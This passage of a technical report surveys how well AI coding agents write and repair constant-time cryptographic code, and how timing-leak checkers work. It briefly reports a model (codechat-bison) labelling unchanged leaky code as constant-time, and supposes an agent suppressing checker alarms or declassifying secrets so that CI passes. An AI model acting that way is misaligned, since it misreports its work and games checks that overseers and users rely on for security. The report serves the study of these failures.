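Manolov and colleagues' list of vulnerabilities includes comparing secrets with Python's ordinary `==`, which may stop at the first difference and so could leak information through timing. A judge that reads source code can spot this comparison but can't measure a leak, and they say their benchmark doesn't capture side channels.

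### Encryption in Rust

Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder for programs that encrypt and decrypt a message. They used two standard algorithms, AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, and four prompt styles, with ten programs for each combination of model, algorithm and prompt style, 240 in all. They found that the algorithm and the prompt made a significant difference, but the choice of model did not.

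That finding is about whether the programs compiled, and only 56 (23.3%) did. The rate was 34.2% for AES-256-GCM and 12.5% for ChaCha20-Poly1305. It was 35.0% for a bare request but 6.7% when the prompt first asked the model to answer questions about security. The three models produced similar numbers of programs that compiled (18, 18 and 20), but all of those from GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder used AES-256-GCM, while 15 of Gemini's 18 used ChaCha20-Poly1305. The compilation rate for each algorithm therefore depended heavily on the model.

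The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of these results. They treat the ten programs in each combination as independent, but Elsayed and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so the programs may have been nearly identical. The compilation rate is also a poor guide to how coding agents would perform, because the most common error was a call to a function that doesn't exist, which an agent could correct after seeing the compiler's error message.

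Elsayed and colleagues ran their own analyser, a set of rules for spotting misuse in source code, on the 56 programs that compiled. It flagged 32 (57%). All 32 used `unwrap()` on a cryptographic operation. This makes the program stop if the operation fails, so an attacker might crash a service by sending it a damaged message. Only two programs, both written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, had critical flaws. One contained a fixed key, and the other encrypted twice with the same nonce. The prompt for the second program first asked the model to name the algorithm's most critical security requirement. Two cases are too few to compare the models' security.

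A general-purpose scanner, CodeQL, missed both critical flaws. It raised two warnings, each about a nonce that the program set to zeros and filled with random bytes on the next line. The specialised rules did better, but they found only 14 of 18 known flaws in a separate trial, and none of them covers timing.

Both studies used models that are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest models in *CIPHER* came out in late 2025. The models in both studies also answered a single prompt, without a compiler or tests to run. The results show which mistakes are common, but they are a poor guide to how often a current agent makes them.

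### Newer models with rules against secret branches

More recently, *CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, the newest from August 2026, on cryptography for small devices. The benchmark has 41 programming tasks, some of which forbid code that branches on a secret. A solution counts only if it passes every functional test and obeys every rule.

In one task, the model has to multiply a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number, a basic step in many signature schemes. It must use a Montgomery ladder, which performs one addition and one doubling for each bit of the secret. The grader rejects a version that uses an `if` statement to decide which points to add and double, because which branch runs depends on the secret, even though both branches do the same amount of work. A correct solution swaps the points with arithmetic. The grader also counts operations to confirm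 that their number doesn't depend on how many bits of the secret are 1.

The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved 95.1% of the tasks. The five strongest models failed only 19 of their 205 attempts, most often because they broke a rule, whereas the weaker models mostly failed functional tests or crashed. Strong models may therefore have more trouble with requirements that don't show in the output than with getting the output right. But the numbers are small, and some of the rules don't concern timing, such as those that forbid calling a ready-made library function.

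These results are encouraging, but the requests stated the rule, so they don't show whether a model would avoid secret branches without being told. They also don't show whether the programs are constant-time, because source rules and operation counts don't measure time. In addition, 31 of the tasks are in Python, whose integer arithmetic takes longer for larger numbers. On the ten tasks in C, where constant-time code is more realistic, the eleven models together succeeded in only 54.5% of attempts.

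### Repairing timing leaks with a checker in the loop

The most direct experiment on timing is three years old. Tol and Sunar (2023), in *ZeroLeak*, built a system much like a coding agent with a timing checker among its tests. The checker, Microwalk, runs a program on many random secrets and looks for branches and memory accesses that vary with them. The system then works in a loop:

1. Microwalk finds a leak and its location in the compiled program, which the system traces back to a line of source code.
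2. The system gives the model the function and a specific instruction, such as to replace a named condition with code that doesn't branch.
3. The model rewrites the function.
4. The system compiles the new version, tests its output and runs Microwalk again. If anything fails, the loop continues.

Tol and Sunar compared how well nine models fixed leaks in 17 short C functions. Within five attempts per leak, GPT-4 fixed all 5 leaks through memory addresses and 12 of 13 through branches. GPT-3.5 fixed 2 of the address leaks and 9 of the branch leaks. None of the other seven models fixed more than one address leak.

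They also had GPT-4 write the encryption standard AES from scratch in C. Its code looked up values in tables at positions that depended on secret data, and Microwalk found leaks on 29 lines. GPT-4 repaired all the affected functions except one, a step in decryption. In one repair, it replaced the tables with code that calculates the values, a design change that a simple search-and-replace tool could not make.

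Tol and Sunar warn that a model may misread "constant-time" as a request for an algorithm whose running time doesn't grow with the size of its input, a common meaning in computer science. Google's codechat-bison returned one leaky function unchanged except for a comment declaring it constant-time. In another failure, a function had no `if` statement but joined three comparisons with C's `&&` operator, which stops at the first false one. The compiler turned it into three branches, and Microwalk caught the problem because it examines the compiled program.

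The experiment shows that even a 2023 model could repair leaks when a tool gave it their exact locations, but not that models notice leaks unprompted. It used Microwalk both to locate the leaks and to check the repairs, so any leak that Microwalk missed would remain in a "fixed" function. Philipp's SPARK library extends the same approach beyond short functions. Coding agents wrote the whole library, and their code had to pass two timing checkers.

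### Constant time as an unchecked intention

Liao, Adegbija and Lysecky (2026), in *Accelerating Post-Quantum Cryptography via LLM-Driven Hardware-Software Co-Design*, used GPT-4o to turn four small functions from the official C code of FALCON, a post-quantum signature scheme, into hardware designs. Each design took about 15 to 20 rounds between the model and the design tools, with a person guiding them. One design ran 2.6 times as fast as the version from a conventional design tool.

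Liao and colleagues asked the model for circuits that always take the same number of steps and avoid decisions based on data. They describe constant time as a "design intent" and did no formal verification or leakage analysis. The rounds of revision corrected syntax, output and circuit speed, because the tools reported on these. The study's timing analysis, as the term is used in hardware design, checked that signals arrive within a clock cycle, not whether the number of cycles depends on a secret. The designs may well be constant-time, because a fixed sequence of steps is natural in hardware, but the study offers no evidence either way.

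The table compares the five studies. Only Tol and Sunar traced the branches and memory accesses of compiled programs.

| Study | Newest model | Check for misuse | Check for timing leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manolov and colleagues | GPT-5.1 (2025) | Language model reads the source | Same model, obvious patterns only |
| Elsayed and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Rules applied to the source | None |
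| Zhou and colleagues | Gemini-3.7-Flash (2026) | Tests and source rules in some tasks | Source rules in some tasks, plus an operation count in the ladder task |
| Tol and Sunar | GPT-4 (2023) | None | Traces of the compiled program |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) | None | None |

No published study appears to have systematically given agents existing constant-time code, asked them to speed it up, tidy it or move it to another processor, and compared its timing behaviour before and after. That experiment would best answer this report's question. Liao and colleagues come closest, since they moved existing code to new hardware for speed, but they didn't check for constant-time behaviour. There is currently no basis for saying whether agents break constant-time code often or rarely.

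### Seven flaws in Cloudflare's CIRCL

There is better evidence that AI tools can find flaws in cryptographic code. *AI meets Cryptography 1* describes how zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic software, reviewed CIRCL, the internet company Cloudflare's library of experimental and post-quantum cryptography. The firm first used general models with instructions from its experts. Claude Opus 4.6 found five of the seven flaws below, and GPT-5.3 found one. The firm's own auditing agent, zkao, found the seventh. All seven are real, and the library's maintainers have fixed them.

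| Flaw | AI's severity rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding errors corrupt the shares of a split signing key | Critical | Low |
| The person submitting a proof can choose how easy it is to forge | High | Low |
| A check of combined signatures doesn't require different messages | Medium | High |
| A valid proof also passes for a false statement with one sign changed | High | Low |
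| A mode that requires a shared key accepts an empty one | Medium | Medium |
| Overflow and rounding corrupt signatures made from several shares | High | Medium |
| Any user's key can unlock any message | Critical | Critical |

The last flaw was in a scheme that encrypts a message for everyone who meets a policy, such as working in finance and being in the United States. To require both conditions, the program should split a secret s into two shares, a random number r and the remainder s − r. Neither share alone reveals anything about s. CIRCL's code made the shares s and 0 instead. These still add up to s, so everyone who met the policy could decrypt the message, and tests of ordinary use passed. But the first share was now the whole secret, and CIRCL also placed every policy inside a larger "and" condition whose first part all users met, so any user could read every message.

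The AI's severity ratings were unreliable. It overrated four flaws and underrated one, a missing check that messages are different, which allows a well-known kind of forgery. The model had recognised the attack but treated preventing it as the library user's responsibility. Cloudflare's ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they reflect the effect on its own services. It gave a low rating to a flaw that let anyone forge a proof, but that flaw might matter a great deal in another company's product.

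People at zkSecurity confirmed each flaw before reporting it, and this checking is now the bottleneck. The firm has scanned more than 200 cryptographic projects and has over a thousand candidate findings waiting for experts to check. It does not report a false-alarm rate for CIRCL, and nobody knows how many flaws the models missed. The review therefore shows that models can find subtle errors, but not that code they have passed is safe. Results also changed quickly with new models. A few weeks after the first scan, GPT-5.4 was finding more flaws than Claude Opus 4.7, reversing the earlier pattern.

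None of the seven flaws concerns timing. Two give wrong results for certain group sizes or combinations of shares, four depend on inputs or parameters that the code should reject, and one breaks secrecy because of a faulty calculation.

### Two timing flaws that AI tools helped to find

AI tools have also helped find timing leaks in widely used code. In August 2025, a system made by the security company AISLE found one in OpenSSL, which secures much of the internet's traffic. The company describes the discovery in *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025!* (Fort, 2025). The leak affected SM2 signatures on 64-bit ARM processors. An optimisation for those processors had introduced a calculation whose number of steps depended on secret data, and the leak went unnoticed for about two years. AISLE's system also proposed replacing that calculation with a constant-time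 one, and OpenSSL adopted this approach.

The official description in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9231* (2025) is more cautious about the danger. Measurements revealed a timing signal that might expose the private key, but AISLE had not tried to recover a key over a network. The repair also did not cover the whole file. The blogger abhinavagarwal07 points out that other code in the file still looks up table entries by a secret index and skips an addition when part of the secret is zero. OpenSSL's code for a similar curve avoids both. A reviewer who finds one leak and fixes it correctly may not have checked the code around it.

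The second flaw was in RustCrypto, a collection of cryptographic libraries, and affected its code for ML-DSA, a standard for post-quantum signatures. As Project Eleven explains, signing repeatedly splits a number r into a coarse part r₁ and a remainder r₀ such that

r ≡ r₁ × 2γ₂ + r₀ (mod q),

where γ₂ and q are public constants. To find r₁, the program divided by 2γ₂. Division can take a variable amount of time, and here the number being divided came partly from the private key. The signatures were correct all along. The fix replaces the division with a multiplication by a constant followed by a shift, which gives the same quotient without a division instruction.

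Records of this flaw differ on how it was found, and they leave AI's role unclear. The advisory from RustSec, which tracks vulnerabilities in Rust software, credits a "constant-time analyzer" that examines compiled code, and doesn't mention AI. The entry in GCVE's *RustCrypto* lists the means of discovery as unknown. But Trail of Bits' *Trophy case* lists the flaw as a finding of the security company's constant-time skill for coding agents. The name "Tob-Scott-A" in PT Security's *PT-2026-2255 · Unknown · Rustcrypto Signatures* (2025) probably refers to Scott Arciszewski, who wrote the skill. The skill's analyser therefore probably flagged the division. But the analyser is an ordinary program, and none of these records shows what, if anything, a language model added.

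### What the Trail of Bits skill does

Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Analysis* describes a skill, which is a package of instructions and programs that a coding agent can load for a particular kind of work. With this skill, the agent runs an analyser that compiles the code and searches the result for instructions whose timing may vary. The agent must then work out which of those instructions handle secrets.

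The second step is necessary because the analyser doesn't track secrets through the program. It flags `data_len / 16`, which divides a public length, just as it flags `secret_coef / GAMMA2`, which divides part of a private key. For every warning, the agent has to trace the number back to its source and explain its verdict. According to Trail of Bits, the main way to misuse the skill is to report the raw warnings as vulnerabilities.

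A "PASSED" result is also easy to misread, because code with a timing leak can pass. By default the analyser reports only division, remainders and weak random-number generators. With an extra option it also reports branches, comparisons that stop early and table lookups, but only as warnings, which don't affect the result. The routine `equal_early`, which leaks a secret tag, contains no division and would pass. Trail of Bits describes comparing authentication tags in a way that stops early as the most common timing bug in real code, and tells agents always to turn the option on.

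No setting lets the analyser detect cache-timing leaks, because it never runs the program. A clean result also applies to only one combination of compiler, processor and optimisation level, and the instructions tell agents to repeat the analysis for others.

How well agents carry out the second step is unknown. Trail of Bits supplies practice files with known answers but has not published agents' scores on them, and its list of verified findings contains only the ML-DSA flaw. The closest evidence comes from another part of Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, where models judged 67 claims about cryptographic engineering and gave reasons. Their verdicts were right 88.5% of the time, but their reasons for the right verdicts earned only 53.4% of the available marks. Most of the 85 wrong verdicts rejected a true claim, and only 13 accepted a false one. If agents behave the same way with code, they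 would raise false alarms more often than they overlook leaks, but a programmer could not rely on their explanations to tell which error they had made.

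## How do checkers detect timing that depends on secrets?

A timing checker is a tool that looks for secret-dependent timing. Some checkers measure how long a program takes, some follow what it does as it runs, and some analyse the code for every possible run. Geimer, Vergnolle and colleagues (2023) classified 34 such tools in *A Systematic Evaluation of Automated Tools for Side-Channel Vulnerabilities Detection*. Some methods need more work from the user than others. With some, a clean result is only evidence that timing doesn't depend on secrets, while with others it can be a proof if certain assumptions hold.

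Of the two tag comparisons from the first section, `equal_early` stops at the first wrong byte, so its timing leaks the secret tag, while `equal_fixed` always goes through all 16 bytes.

### Measuring running time

The most direct method is to run the code many times and check whether its running time varies with the secret. The best-known tool of this kind is dudect, which Geimer and colleagues describe as working in four steps:

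1. It prepares two classes of secret. In one class the secret always has the same value, and in the other it is random for every run.
2. It runs the function on secrets from both classes and reads the processor's cycle counter to time each run.
3. It discards the slowest measurements as noise.
4. It applies Welch's t-test, which compares the gap between the two average times with the gap that noise alone would be likely to produce.

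The test calculates

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average times of the two classes, v₁ and v₂ are their variances (the squares of the standard deviations), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. If t is far enough from zero in either direction, dudect reports a leak.

Suppose the averages are 1,000 and 1,002 cycles and both standard deviations are 50. With 10,000 runs per class, t is −2 / √(2,500/10,000 + 2,500/10,000), or about −2.8. With 100,000 runs per class, it is about −8.9. If the threshold is 4.5, a common choice in side-channel testing, only the longer test detects the leak. Reaching the threshold takes about 2 × (4.5 × 50 / 2)² ≈ 25,300 runs per class, and a timing difference half as large would take four times as many.

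A lower threshold would find small leaks sooner but also raise more false alarms. Noise alone produces a t statistic with an absolute value of 2.8 or more about once in 200 tests, and dudect repeats its test as measurements accumulate.

Whether a two-cycle leak matters depends on the attacker. *DISARM* (Suha, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an attacker measuring over a network can only distinguish differences of roughly 5 to 50 cycles or more, while one with physical access may be able to measure timing almost to the cycle. The network figure is a rule of thumb and not a safe limit, because an attacker can detect smaller differences by averaging over more measurements.

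The choice of classes matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose a user tests `equal_early` with one fixed guess. If the guess equals the fixed tag, the fixed class takes 16 steps and the random class about one, so dudect finds the leak quickly. If they differ in the first byte, the fixed class takes one step and the random class takes 1.004 on average. At five cycles per step and the same noise as before, reaching the threshold would require more than 250 million runs per class.

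dudect needs little from the user beyond a short wrapper that sets up the two classes and calls the function. It also needs no leakage model. Because it times real hardware, it can catch leaks that the other methods leave out, such as a multiplication instruction whose time depends on the numbers. But it doesn't locate the leak, and a bias in the measuring setup can look like one. A clean result is evidence that any difference between the two chosen classes is too small for that many measurements to reveal.

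### Tracking secrets through a run

Adam Langley's ctgrind, released in 2010, avoids measuring time by reusing Memcheck, a memory-error detector in the program-analysis framework Valgrind. Memcheck warns when a program branches on uninitialised memory. It tracks whether each bit of data has a defined value and updates this record as the program calculates. Langley's idea was to label the secret as undefined, so that Memcheck reports every branch and memory address that depends on it.

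The user marks the tag as undefined. In `equal_early`, comparing the tag's first byte with the guess then gives an undefined result, and the program branches on it, so Memcheck reports the line on the first run. In `equal_fixed`, the variable `diff` becomes undefined, but the loop branches only on its counter, which is public. Memcheck then reports only the server's final decision to accept or reject the message, and the user removes that report by declassifying the answer.

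A single run can cover every secret, because if no branch or address in the run depends on the secret, any other secret would make the program run the same instructions and access the same addresses. In principle, a clean result therefore proves that the code is constant-time for that public input, in a leakage model that counts only branches and addresses. It doesn't cover other public inputs, which may reach code that the run didn't. Fourné, De Almeida Braga and colleagues, in *These results must be false*, likewise describe the guarantee of such tools as limited to the code that the test cases cover.

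ctgrind itself no longer works with recent versions of Valgrind. TIMECOP uses the same method and is still maintained, and MemSan applies a similar one through the Clang compiler's memory sanitizer. With MemSan, users have to compile all the relevant code with the sanitizer switched on, because it ignores any part without it.

Valgrind may also run different code from what runs in practice. Cryptographic libraries often choose an implementation to suit the processor, and Valgrind simulates a processor that has only the instructions Valgrind supports. When Geimer and colleagues applied ctgrind to one encryption mode in OpenSSL, it reported 70 leaks in a fallback that real processors rarely use. It never checked the faster constant-time version that they normally run.

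Secret tracking also raises false alarms when a value depends on the secret but a condition based on it always has the same result. Adjonyo and colleagues give an example based on code from the signature scheme RYDE:

```c
acc = secret | 0x1;
if (acc == 0)
    rank = 0;
else
    rank = 1;
```

The first line sets the lowest bit of `acc` to 1, so `acc` is never zero and the program always takes the second branch. TIMECOP reports the branch anyway. The researchers at first judged the original alert genuine, and RYDE's developers agreed, but a more precise tool later proved it false.

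### Comparing traces from different secrets

Microwalk, the checker in Tol and Sunar's repair loop, compares runs on different secrets. It records the branch targets and memory addresses of each run as a trace, then calculates the mutual information between secrets and traces, which measures in bits how much a trace reveals about the secret. If a program has no randomness and kⱼ of N different, equally likely secrets produce trace j, the score is

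I = −Σⱼ (kⱼ/N) log₂(kⱼ/N).

With 16 secrets, the score is 0 bits if all traces are the same, 1 bit if the secrets split evenly between two traces, and 4 bits if every trace is different. Microwalk can calculate the score for a single instruction as well as for the whole program, which lets it locate a leak.

Any difference Microwalk finds between traces is real, but it misses a leak if the chosen secrets all produce the same trace. Microwalk's developers recommend 16 traces. With one fixed guess and 16 random tags, `equal_early` would stop at the first byte every time in about 94% of tests, since (255/256)¹⁶ ≈ 0.94, and Microwalk would report nothing. ctgrind would find the same leak in one run. A Microwalk user could choose tags that share their first bytes with the guess, but they would need to know already that stopping early is a danger.

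False alarms arise when traces differ for reasons unrelated to the secret. In Geimer and colleagues' tests, Microwalk reported leaks that were probably spurious in code that selects an implementation at start-up. Randomness inside the program can also cause false alarms.

*DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that reduces each trace to instruction counts. It sorts the instructions that a program executes into 13 classes, such as integer loads, vector multiplications and branches, and reports a violation if the count for any class changes with the secret input. A password comparison like `equal_early`, compiled without optimisation, executed 242 integer loads when the input fully matched the password "secret" and 153 when the input was "secure". A constant-time version executed 259 for both inputs.

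The tool was right about all 22 programs in the main test set and exposed each leak within five runs. But most of those programs are short textbook examples, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tool works on large libraries.

Counting instructions also misses some leaks that the usual leakage model covers. A table lookup at a secret position executes the same instructions for every position, so the counts stay the same even though the address leaks. The counts can also miss a branch that depends on a secret if both sides do equal work, as in the version of the Montgomery ladder that Zhou and colleagues' benchmark rejects. Njungle and colleagues say their method doesn't cover cache effects and suggest combining it with timing measurements.

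### Analysing all runs at once

ct-verif checks pairs of runs by analysing two copies of the program side by side. It gives both copies the same public input and different secrets, and inserts a check before every branch and memory access that the two copies agree. In `equal_early`, the check before the branch amounts to

```c
assert((tag1[i] != guess[i]) == (tag2[i] != guess[i]));
```

ct-verif then uses a program verifier to try to prove that no such check can ever fail. This one fails if, for example, the guess and the first tag begin with 0 and the second tag begins with 1. In `equal_fixed`, the branches and addresses depend only on the loop counter, so the checks hold for every pair of tags.

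Binsec/Rel applies a similar idea to the compiled program through symbolic execution, which runs a program on placeholders instead of actual values. Along each path, it builds logical formulas for the branches and addresses in two runs with the same public input. A solver then searches for two secrets that would make those branches or addresses differ. If the solver finds a pair, Binsec/Rel reports it as an example of the leak. If the tool explores every path and the solver shows that none has such a pair, the program is constant-time under the leakage model. In practice, Binsec/Rel follows loops only up to a limit, so its proof covers only executions within that limit.

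ct-verif offers a stronger guarantee because it has no such limit, but it analyses LLVM's intermediate representation, a form of the program partway between source and machine code. It therefore can't detect leaks that the compiler adds later. Some programming languages apply static analysis even earlier, through type systems that reject forbidden operations on secrets.

Even a proof covers only the program that the checker analysed. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues constructed leaky programs that ct-verif and Binsec accepted. Both tools convert a program to another form before analysing it, and the conversion had removed the leak. The researchers stress that these artificial examples do not invalidate the tools' general approach to real code. In a related experiment with a real leak, they used RetDec, a decompiler, to convert a vulnerable binary into a form that ct-verif could read. RetDec replaced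 a secret-dependent branch with an instruction that selects a value without branching, so ct-verif correctly judged the converted program constant-time, although the original still leaked.

The table summarises the methods. "Model" means a leakage model of branches and addresses.

| Method | Needs from the user | Can miss | Can wrongly flag | Clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement (dudect) | A wrapper and two classes of secret | Small or rare leaks, and secrets outside the two classes | Bias in the measurements | Evidence |
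| Secret tracking (ctgrind, TIMECOP) | Marked secrets and a test run | Code the run doesn't reach | Conditions whose result never changes | In principle a proof for the tested public input, under the model |
| Trace comparison (Microwalk, DALC-CT) | A set of secrets to try | Leaks that those secrets don't trigger | Differences from randomness or start-up code | Evidence |
| Static analysis (ct-verif) | Marked secrets and the code of every function called | Leaks the compiler adds later | Safe code that it can't analyse precisely | Proof under the model |
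| Symbolic execution (Binsec/Rel) | Marked secrets and a realistic starting state for memory | Code beyond its time or loop limits | Little, if the setup is accurate | Proof under the model, up to the loop limits, if it explores every path |

### How the tools compare on real libraries

Geimer and colleagues ran five tools, including two versions of Binsec/Rel, on 25 cryptographic operations from the libraries OpenSSL, MbedTLS and BearSSL, with a one-hour limit per analysis. The counts of leaky instructions for three of the operations illustrate the pattern.

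| Operation | Binsec/Rel2 | ctgrind | Microwalk | dudect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES with secret table lookups (BearSSL) | 36 in 0.1 s | 36 in 0.2 s | 36 in 1.4 s | Leak after 101 s |
| AES without table lookups (BearSSL) | Secure, 0.3 s | None in 0.2 s | None in 1.6 s | None in an hour |
| RSA decryption (OpenSSL) | 1, then out of time | 321 in 1.3 s | 46 in 52 s | Leak after 619 s |

The tools mostly agreed on symmetric encryption such as AES, where both parties share one key. However, dudect missed the table lookups in one OpenSSL version of AES. That version loads the tables into the cache before using them, so the lookups take about the same time.

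The tools' results differed much more on RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, whose calculations are longer and more complicated. Binsec/Rel2 usually ran out of time, and ctgrind reported so many leaks that the results were hard to interpret. The leak counts aren't fully comparable, because Microwalk analysed a 64-bit version of each program while the other tools analysed a 32-bit version.

A true violation of the constant-time rule isn't always a vulnerability. OpenSSL and MbedTLS disguise the numbers in RSA calculations with fresh random values, a defence called blinding. Geimer and colleagues judged that blinding made the reported leaks unexploitable in practice. In BearSSL, ctgrind and Binsec/Rel2 flagged code that stops early if a signing key is invalid, which is also harmless.

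Geimer and colleagues also tested the tools on vulnerabilities that researchers had already published, and identified three main reasons why tools fail to find them:

- Some tools don't support SIMD instructions, which process several values at once and are common in fast cryptographic code.
- Some tools miss implicit flows, in which a secret decides which branch runs and the branch then sets another variable. No calculation copies the secret into that variable, but its value still reveals something about the secret.
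- Some secrets first appear inside the function under test, as in key generation, so the user can't simply mark an input as secret.

### Testing candidates for a signature standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is choosing additional post-quantum signature schemes and expects candidates to resist timing attacks. Adjonyo and colleagues built a system that automatically sets up four checkers (TIMECOP, Binsec/Rel2, dudect and RTLF) and used it on 302 versions of 15 candidate schemes. RTLF is a statistical tool, like dudect, and lets the user set the rate of false alarms. They analysed only the signing function and treated every input except the private key as public.

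Adjonyo and colleagues reviewed a sample of the alerts by hand and reported 26 problems to the schemes' developers. The developers fixed five, acknowledged ten more without fixing them, rejected nine as unexploitable, and had not responded to the other two. All five fixed problems were memory accesses whose addresses depended on secret data. In the scheme Preon, for example, the bundled AES code used secret values as indexes into a table, a weakness that researchers had described about twenty years earlier. Adjonyo and colleagues did not try to recover keys, so the fixes show that the developers took the leaks seriously, but not that an attack would have worked.

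TIMECOP raised 10,247 distinct alerts and Binsec/Rel2 raised 598. The researchers checked 76 of the TIMECOP alerts by hand and found that 67.1% were false, while all 24 of the Binsec/Rel2 alerts they checked were real violations. But Binsec/Rel2 ran out of time or memory before it explored all the code. In the sample, TIMECOP found everything that Binsec/Rel2 found except leaks through multiplication. It also found 13 real violations in code that Binsec/Rel2 never reached.

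The lack of violations reported by Binsec/Rel2 for four of the schemes is therefore only evidence, not proof, that they are secure. The researchers had also set the tool up to find violations rather than prove their absence, although it can do both. They fixed the public inputs and marked only one byte of the key as secret.

Many of the harmless violations came from rejection sampling, in which a program draws random-looking numbers derived from the secret and discards any that fall outside a permitted range. The number of draws varies, so the running time does too. An attacker learns only about the discarded numbers, which the program never uses. Others came from private keys, which often also contain public data, because TIMECOP treated the whole key as secret.

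The statistical tools were hard to use on these schemes. dudect's usual comparison of a fixed key with random keys doesn't suit them, because rejection sampling makes the running time vary for harmless reasons. The researchers instead compared keys that had a particular bit set to 0 with keys that had it set to 1. They did this for three bits of each key, with about 100,000 measurements per class where possible, so a clean result covers only those three bits. Testing every bit would raise many false alarms, because they had set RTLF to allow a false alarm in 9% of tests. At that rate, even three independent tests of leak-free code would produce at least one false alarm about 25% of the time.

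Adjonyo and colleagues recommend starting with the alerts from Binsec/Rel2, because they are the most likely to be real, and then using TIMECOP for the code that Binsec/Rel2 didn't reach. Timing measurements on the actual hardware come last, to check for leaks that the leakage model omits. *FreeSBee* (2026) combines methods in a similar way, using a static analyser to compare a program's shortest and longest possible running times and then applying Welch's t-test to real measurements.

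They also ask developers to document where a value stops being secret. For example, a signature depends on the private key, but anyone may see it once the program has calculated it. For every alert, an outside reviewer has to work out whether the value is still secret, while the person who wrote the scheme often knows at once.

### Why developers rarely use these tools

A 2022 survey of 44 developers from 27 cryptographic libraries found that most wanted constant-time code but did not use tools to check for it, because setting them up took too much time and expertise. To find out where people get stuck, Fourné and colleagues paid 24 graduate students to spend up to 16 hours each working with these tools. The researchers installed the tools beforehand, which removed one known obstacle. Each participant first used one tool on ten short programs, then used that tool and a second one to examine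 parts of real cryptographic libraries.

After the short programs, the participants rated their tool on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, where a score above 68 is better than average for software.

| Tool | Method | Usability score |
|---|---|---|
| TIMECOP | Secret tracking | 71.2 |
| haybale-pitchfork | Symbolic execution | 64.4 |
| dudect | Measurement | 53.1 |
| MemSan | Secret tracking | 49.5 |
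| Binsec/Rel | Symbolic execution | 33.5 |
| ct-verif | Static analysis | 30.6 |

ct-verif, which offers the strongest guarantee, was the hardest to use. Nobody who used it solved the second task. Once the participants had received a tutorial and example solutions, three out of four solved the third, so much of the difficulty lay in poor documentation and not in the method. With only about four people for each tool, the scores can't separate tools that are close together.

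One of the short programs randomly branched on a secret in only 1 of 256 runs. The researchers expected this to defeat statistical tools, but three quarters of the participants using dudect, a statistical tool, solved the task, compared with a quarter of those using TIMECOP. A single TIMECOP run would almost always miss the leaky branch. The figures may partly reflect how well participants read code, since some gave up on their tool and looked for the leak themselves.

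The real libraries were much harder. Ten participants never managed to run a tool on one, often because they couldn't compile the library in the form the tool required. Twelve reported that they could not detect any violations, although every library had known ones. Many had little confidence in their results. Cryptographers who know a library well would probably do better. *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found similar complaints about unclear output among 16 experienced users of tools that verify communication protocols.

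Coding agents might cope better with some of these obstacles because they routinely compile unfamiliar projects and read long error reports, but neither usability study tested this. Philipp's agents worked successfully with two timing checkers, though Philipp had built the gate that ran the checkers.

### Running a checker on every change

Many projects use continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests the software whenever someone proposes a change. If the service also runs a timing checker, an agent's edit has to pass it as well as the functional tests. Microwalk-CI is a version of Microwalk designed for CI. It compares traces more efficiently by merging them into a tree of function calls, supports JavaScript, and produces readable reports that CI services can display. Trail of Bits' analyser can also run as an automatic job on a project's source files.

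Fourné and colleagues consider a few minutes acceptable for such a check, but not hours. In Geimer and colleagues' benchmark, ctgrind finished every operation in under two seconds, while Microwalk took between about one second and 14 minutes. dudect runs until it finds a timing difference or reaches a limit that the project sets. A small leak may need more measurements than that limit allows.

A library that starts with hundreds of harmless violations would fail the check on every change, so Fourné and colleagues recommend a mode that reports only changes since the last version. Users may also want to suppress known false alarms, but the researchers warn that people can hide real leaks this way, by mistake or out of laziness. An agent could do the same if it can edit the list of suppressed alarms or declassify a value that is still secret.

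A CI check also covers only the code that its tests run. If an agent replaces `equal_fixed` with a call to `memcmp`, a checker that already tests this function with a marked tag may catch the change, but only if it can follow the program into the C library. Fourné and colleagues built one of their tasks around `memcmp` because they expected some tools to miss the leak for this reason. If the agent instead adds a new function that compares tags, the checker won't examine it until someone writes a test for it.

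Real leaks often come from new uses of old code. Geimer and colleagues found that most of the timing vulnerabilities published between 2017 and 2022 were known weaknesses in new places. OpenSSL, for example, had both fast variable-time routines and constant-time ones, and used the constant-time version only if the calling code had set a flag on the secret number. Programmers repeatedly forgot the flag, including in code for signatures, key generation and password-based login. The code still gave correct results, and a checker that tested only the constant-time routine would have found nothing wrong. Geimer and colleagues therefore recommend checking how the rest of a library calls its cryptographic routines, as well as the routines themselves.

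## Does the compiled program keep the timing behaviour of its source?

The compiled program often keeps the timing behaviour of its source, but nothing guarantees it. An optimising compiler may replace the programmer's calculation with any other that gives the same output, even if the timing differs. GCC and Clang, the usual compilers for C, also have no standard way to mark data as secret. The compiler can therefore add a branch to a branch-free routine after an agent makes a harmless-looking edit, or when only the compiler version or a build setting changes.

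### One selection, from source to machine code

Kyber is the post-quantum encryption scheme that became the standard ML-KEM. It encodes each bit of a secret message as a number, 0 for a 0 bit and 1665 for a 1 bit. An `if` statement could leak the bit, so Kyber's reference code uses a mask, here in simplified form:

```c
mask  = -(bit & 1);    /* all zeros or all ones */
coeff = mask & 1665;   /* 0 or 1665 */
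```

Clang belongs to the LLVM project and uses its optimiser, which can turn these lines into a branch in three steps:

1. An early optimisation rewrites them as "0 if the bit is 0, otherwise 1665", a single `select` instruction in LLVM's intermediate representation. Bernstein (2025), in *The cryptoint library*, attributes the problem to a change in LLVM from July 2022, but did not confirm this by testing the versions before and after it.
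2. For 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, LLVM translates `select` into a conditional move, which either copies a value or keeps the old one. The code still has no branch.
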